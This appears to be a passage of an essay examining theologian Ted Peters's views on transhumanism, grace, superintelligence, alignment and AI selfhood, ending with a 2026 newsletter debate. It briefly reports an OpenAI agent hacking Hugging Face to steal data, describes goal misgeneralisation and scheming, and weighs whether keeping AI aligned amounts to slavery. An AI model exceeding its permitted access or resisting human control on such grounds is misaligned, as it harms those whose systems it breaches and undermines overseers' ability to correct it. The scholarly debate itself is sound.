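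In the same reply, Cannon granted the charge that Christian transhumanists tend towards a Pelagian view of sin, but said that this was compatible with Christianity. In *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology* (2024), an answer to the Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot, he added that people rely on power beyond themselves all the time and should extend this grace to others. Cannon therefore treats grace as help that people receive and can pass on, whereas Peters understands it first of all as God's forgiveness.

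Cannon's position rests on a different idea of God. In *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2015), he explains that the Mormon God did not create matter and was once as human beings are now. Cannon wants humanity to learn to be God, by which he means compassionate creators who raise one another up. For a Lutheran, no amount of learning closes the gap between creature and creator. Still, Cannon agrees with Peters that tools are neither good nor evil in themselves. He also has his own reason to be wary of compulsory virtue. In the Mormon story, God chose a world with real risk of evil over a safe one because only the risky world could produce new creators.

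Micah Redding, founder of the Christian Transhumanist Association, is closer to Peters. In *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2023) he points out that Christians have always used technology, from the farming behind the bread and wine of Communion to hospitals and the printing press. He considers technology "part of God's story of redemption". A discussion paper from ISCAST (2025), an Australian network for Christianity and science, includes a chapter arguing that Christianity and transhumanism need each other.

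After his interview with Cannon, Peters asked whether technology is a means of grace and answered that every advance can be a blessing or a curse, and that only divine grace can deliver people from this ambiguity. His answer does not quite settle the question. Printers spread Luther's Bible and also his tracts against the Jews, yet few Lutherans would conclude that God could not have worked through the Bible. Lutherans also believe that grace comes through water, bread and wine, so they cannot object to technology merely because it is material. A stronger answer would be that Christians trust baptism and Communion because they believe God attached a promise to them, and that nobody has received such a promise about brain implants.

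Peters gives a fuller answer in the 2024 article, with three conditions for a Christian theology of technology. Christians should thank God for human creativity, treat technology as a tool and never as an end, and be realistic about sin and rely on grace for salvation. The first condition rests on an idea from the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner, who called human beings God's "created co-creators". They are co-creators because they bring new things into the world, and created because they owe that ability to God. Redding also accepts this description. Peters thinks gratitude for this gift protects inventors from the pride of supposing they can do everything themselves.

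Peters's realism about sin limits what he thinks these co-creators can achieve. An uploaded or endlessly repaired person would remain estranged from God for ever, a condition he calls "unredeemed immortality". For Peters, the cross shows what human beings are like, because there they chose a scapegoat and killed him, and the risen Christ shows what God means them to become. Technology might keep people alive for a very long time, but he does not believe it could bring about that change.

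The article also cites Ronald Cole-Turner, who agrees that Christian hope reaches beyond anything creation can produce by itself, but holds that God's transforming presence always works through creation and can work through technology. Peters praises this as a firmer bridge between Christianity and transhumanism. If Peters accepts this view, he can still say that technology does not save on its own, but he can no longer treat grace and technology as separate alternatives.

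The idea of the co-creator also sets no limit on how far Christians may take enhancement. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*, the religion scholar Calvin Mercer starts from the same idea and supports, with qualifications, even the creation of a posthuman species. Mercer had earlier argued, in *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings*, that the apostle Paul let Gentiles follow Christ without circumcision because God's grace does not require an altered body. By that reasoning, an implant neither helps nor hinders salvation. Peters says in his column that enhancement contributes nothing to holiness, but that people who have already begun a holy life would welcome any help a new technology might offer.

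## Hopes for a benevolent superintelligence

A superintelligent machine might make many of the choices that an enhanced person would still have to make herself. Some people hope that such a machine would cure diseases, keep the peace and run the world better than humans have. Its goals would then matter more than the state of any one person's will. Peters has written about this hope mostly since 2024. His essays question both whether anyone can build the machine and what it could do for people, and his doubts about building it have become less convincing with time.

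### Whether anyone can build it

Peters (2024), in *Cybertheology and the Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on two sceptics. Erik Larson argues that AI researchers take for granted the intelligence they are trying to build and have no theory of how processing data could turn into understanding. Mounir Shita works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people in all kinds of mental work. He says that hoping specialised programs will add up to a general one is like "sprinkling a little magic" on complex algorithms.

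In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025), Peters judged AGI and superintelligence "unlikely though not impossible". He knew OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of logic and pattern recognition. But he thought language models only use statistics to complete sentences, and that AGI with a self would need a different design, perhaps with a body and emotions.

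The evidence on capability has gone against him. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. That figure was about one hour in March 2025 and has risen steeply since, with a doubling time of months. Engineers have made this progress without the theory that Larson found missing. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the results do not show that a machine can do everything a person can. But engineers also write software to build better AI, and the Singularity depends on machines taking over that work.

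Peters has shifted too. In a 2026 reply to Calvin Mercer, he called it "realistic to speculate" about the implications of posthumanism. He opened *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* with the news that an OpenAI agent had hacked the company Hugging Face to steal its data, and he compared the agent to a tiger escaping from a zoo.

Peters's argument about grace does not depend on doubts about engineering. In the abstract of his 2019 article on agape, he calls the vision of a posthuman superintelligence "not only unrealistic" but likely to bring the tragedy of a false messiah. He could withdraw the first objection and keep the second. If progress stopped, that would not show that anyone needs grace.

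The doubts do not weaken his call for regulation either, since even a small chance of human extinction is a reason for caution. The 2024 article cites the statement in which some 350 technologists, including Kurzweil, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Ahmed Khater*, Peters says he "enthusiastically" agrees that religious and governmental authorities should set guidelines and guardrails.

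### Whether intelligence would make it good

In the 2019 essay, Peters wrote that transhumanism "assumes enhanced intelligence has redemptive power". Many people who hope for a good superintelligence do not share this assumption. According to Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be more intelligent than any chemist or diplomat and still have making paper clips as its only goal. People who accept this thesis do not expect greater intelligence to make a machine good, so they work on *alignment*, the attempt to give AI systems goals that suit human beings.

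People who hope to make a superintelligence benevolent by aligning it already accept Peters's claim that intelligence does not supply its own ends. His original argument applies to people like Kurzweil, who see a purpose in the growth of intelligence itself. To answer the first group, he needs an argument about alignment.

In an October 2025 post, Peters discusses a book by Adam Becker, who calls Silicon Valley's utopian hopes an "ideology of technological salvation" and includes alignment in it: "Align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest." Becker sees no basis for thinking that an aligned AGI would remove every threat to humanity's existence. Yet Peters ends the post by recommending that people keep AI aligned with human values. The two positions are compatible if alignment is a precaution, because Becker is criticizing the belief that everything will be fine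 once AI is aligned.

Peters goes further in the 2025 article and asks, "alignment with which human values?" He quotes the ethicists Tricia Griffin, Brian Patrick Green and Jos Welie, who point out that the makers of automated systems are not morally neutral. Even without a doctrine of sin, one can see that a machine that perfectly served its makers would also serve their greed and their quarrels. Molhoek and Peters (2024), in *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, add that human control is no safeguard if the human in control is malicious.

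But an aligned machine would not necessarily be as bad as the people who made it. Flawed people have written constitutions that later restrained them. Niebuhr himself thought that democracy is possible because people are capable of justice, and necessary because they are inclined to injustice. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed a machine that would act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Peters has an answer to the first condition, which implies that the trouble is ignorance. He would find the second harder to dismiss because it relies on the better side of a divided will.

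### Amodei as thesis and antithesis

In the fourth part of *Technological Salvation?*, Peters borrows a scheme from Hegel. The thesis is that powerful AI will bring utopia and transhumanism will bring immortality. The antithesis comes from traditional believers, who call this idolatry and urge a return to God's promises. The synthesis treats AI as a tool that people hold in trust from God and use for God's purposes, which is close to Peters's own view of humans as created co-creators.

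Peters's example of the thesis is "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines that within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, people could defeat most diseases, lift billions out of poverty and see a revival of liberal democracy. The title, taken from a poem by Richard Brautigan, suits Peters's argument. Near the start, however, Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and calls it dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms".

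This disclaimer does not settle whether the hope is religious, since people can hold a religious hope while denying that they do. But the goods in the passage Peters quotes are health, prosperity and fair government, which belong to civil righteousness. His argument is much weaker against hopes for these goods than against the transhumanist promise of everlasting life, which he groups with them.

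Peters treats Amodei's January 2026 sequel, "The Adolescence of Technology", as partly antithesis, because its account of what might go wrong borders on "the terrifying". The sequel fits the antithesis only loosely, because Amodei still thinks people can manage the risks, and because warning of danger differs from calling people to repent of idolatry.

The main disagreement is about which people are dangerous. According to Peters's summary of the 2024 essay, humanity will have to cooperate with AI and "sideline bad actors". But if sin affects every will, it also affects the people doing the sidelining. Critics of concentrated power make a similar argument without relying on theology.

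### The seven marks of intelligence

Peters also doubts that a machine without a self could be intelligent. The 2025 article lists seven marks of natural intelligence: interiority, intentionality, communication, adaptation, problem-solving, self-reflection and judgment. He writes that most mammals show all seven and that single cells, which have no brain, show some. He had set out these criteria in a 2017 essay called "Where There's Life There's Intelligence", and that title suggests a single cell can count as intelligent with only some of the marks.

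Peters holds machines to a stricter test than amoebas. Current AI systems communicate, adapt and solve problems, yet he concludes that machine calculation "is not yet intelligent". Comparing people with machines, he says that "only humans can render judgment", his seventh mark of intelligence, but amoebas cannot render judgment either.

Peters's best defence is that intelligence always belongs to a self with goals of its own, so his marks of intelligence were never a checklist. In the 2024 article he describes simple organisms that seek nutrients and avoid harm. An amoeba finds food for itself and goes on living, whereas a program that finds food for somebody gains nothing. On this view, a machine that showed six of the marks without a self would only be imitating them.

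The defence depends on what a self is, and Peters gives two accounts. In the first, selfhood is "centered consciousness", a point of view from which someone looks out on the world, which excludes the amoeba. In the second, the self may be unconscious as long as it sets goals and pursues them. This includes the amoeba, but might also include an AI agent that breaks a large task into goals of its own. Peters can reply that the agent's goals came from its makers and were not "self-generated", but the amoeba's goals came from natural selection. The amoeba still differs from the agent in that it is alive and can die, though this is a fact about organisms more than about selves.

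The definition also lets Peters deny that a machine is intelligent whatever it does, even if it designs vaccines or wins wars. People who hope for superintelligence, or fear it, mostly care about what it would do. Some might even prefer it to have no self. Peters cites Primož Krašovec of the University of Ljubljana, who welcomes a machine intelligence free of the craving that, in the Buddhist view he draws on, distorts human thought.

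### Rival superintelligences

In the 2024 article, Peters asks whether two superintelligences, each with a centred self, would live in harmony or repeat the fall of Adam and Eve. He takes the problem from the writer Calum Chace, who points out that a single superintelligence would only have to be well disposed towards people, while several would also have to be well disposed towards one another. Peters compares this to a chess game with many queens, in which humans are the pawns.

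The fall is an odd comparison, because Adam and Eve break with God rather than fight each other. Cain's murder of Abel would be closer. The danger also does not require sin, since two machines with no selves could fight over the same electricity if each needed it for a different goal. In theological terms, a superintelligent self might need grace as much as people do. Peters does not say whether it could receive any, but he quotes the Romanian Orthodox theologian Marius Dorobantu, who sees nothing in Christian theology that would stop an AI from becoming a person or becoming religious.

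### Whether alignment would be slavery

Peters follows Kant in holding that a person is an end and never merely a tool. If a machine became a self, people might owe it the same respect, and he asks whether forcing it to stay aligned would then enslave it. He sees two unhappy outcomes and ends the article without choosing between them. Guardrails might prevent a machine self from ever appearing, so nobody would learn whether one could. Or people might create one, keep it under human control and become "slavers".

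Peters reaches the question through a distinction from alignment research. *Outer alignment* means specifying a reward that captures what people want. *Inner alignment* means making sure that the trained system pursues it, even in new situations. Peters thinks that a system which aligns itself with human values, or schemes against them, sounds like "moral intelligence at work", but a system can be misaligned without any grasp of right and wrong. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right and ignored it, because it had learned the wrong goal.

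Slavery also overrides purposes a person already has, whereas training forms an AI's purposes, much as an upbringing forms a child's. This weakens the charge of slavery but does not remove it, since it would be wrong to design a person to enjoy servitude. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this worry through fictional memoirs of humans aligned to ants. In one, the humans never develop science. The story shows what a superior mind might lose by serving an inferior one, though Conitzer does not offer it as an argument for setting a superintelligence free.

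Peters thinks the problem has not arisen yet. His *Debating AI. Noreen Herzfeld asks* features Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian, discussing research that Anthropic published in July 2026 on its model Claude. The researchers found an internal workspace that holds concepts that may never appear in Claude's answer. Herzfeld accepts this as "access consciousness", in which information is available for reasoning. She denies that Claude has phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, because it has no body and no sense of self. For example, it can link "swing" with "happy" without ever having been on a swing.

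Peters responds "Whew!" and concludes that Claude "remains a tool", but the evidence does not justify his relief. Herzfeld reports that Anthropic said its experiments do not show that Claude can feel anything, which does not rule out that it can. According to the newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that no available test can settle whether an AI is conscious.

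Peters's own theology further complicates waiting for proof that a machine is a self. He follows the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber in holding that a person becomes an "I" only in relation to a "Thou", and he adds that a self develops partly because others acknowledge its dignity. If so, treating every machine as a tool until it proves to be a self may deny it the acknowledgment it would need to become one.

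### The 2026 debate

In 2026 Peters invited scholars to debate in his newsletter whether society should support AI that enhances humanity and even generates a posthuman species. Much of the discussion concerns *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching), published on 25 May 2026. In the introduction, reproduced in the Vatican Observatory's *Pope Leo XIV's First Encyclical on Artificial Intelligence*, the pope presents humanity with a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and people live together. He also warns against an outlook that "promises a purely technical form of salvation", a complaint Peters makes in almost the same words. Peters has praised the encyclical as the right starting point for AI guidelines.

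Hava Tirosh-Samuelson argues against the proposition. She calls transhumanism a programme for the "planned obsolescence" of humanity, but her case does not depend on anyone building a superintelligence. Most of it concerns harm that AI is doing now, including surveillance, lost jobs, loneliness and the drain on water and minerals. She wants governments to regulate AI and to tax technology companies to compensate people who have lost their livelihoods.

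Arvin Gouw replies that she conflates AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism. He points out that software that helps to diagnose cancer does not replace humanity, and that a device that restores movement to a paralysed patient is a treatment. He also thinks her story of inevitable destruction mirrors the transhumanist story of inevitable progress. Both points are fair, though Peters's proposition encourages the confusion by mentioning enhancement and a new species in the same sentence. Gouw's deeper, theological objection is that she treats human nature as fixed, whereas he looks to Christ for what human beings will become and can imagine technology playing a part in that change. He says his comments are not really a rebuttal, and he agrees with her that transhumanism can become a Pelagian attempt at self-salvation.

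Mercer bases his qualified yes on the idea that dignity comes from God and not from intelligence. More intelligent beings would therefore not outrank humans, and humans would lose nothing by sharing the world with them. He reverses the pope's use of Babel, seeing an echo of it in the pride of people who think only their own kind can matter. He also compares posthumans to intelligent aliens, whom some theologians have already accommodated in their theology. Peters responds only to the part he agrees with, that technological progress "cannot save us from our sinful condition", and closes with "Need I say more?" A fuller reply would have helped, because Mercer had argued that Christians may support a posthuman species without expecting salvation from it.

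The ethicist Carolina Sanz de la Fuente also supports posthuman technology, though more cautiously, and says that nobody should expect salvation from AI. Neither of these two supporters defends the hope that Peters set out to criticise. Sanz de la Fuente blames the world's troubles on a lack of love and connection, and thinks the pope's focus on human beings may be part of the problem. She would grant AI a limited "dignity as a quality", an idea from Bostrom, so that programmers and users think about how they treat it.

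Peters responds most fully to her proposal. He fears that if dignity depends on qualities, beings with more of them will compete for dominance and ordinary people will lose out. Eric Schwitzgebel takes up the same worry in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, noting that a theory that grounds human worth in reason might give a better reasoner superhuman standing. He adds that such theories probably need an egalitarian form, which would weaken the inference from better reasoning to higher standing.

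Peters says he would not risk the equal dignity of each person "even if the metaphysics on which it is constructed is being superseded". This is a prudential argument that an atheist can accept. The philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, welcomes the encyclical while denying that human uniqueness needs a theological foundation. But Peters makes a machine's dignity depend on a quality, selfhood. He can avoid contradiction by treating selfhood as a threshold, so that all selves have equal worth and a superintelligent one counts for no more than a human being.
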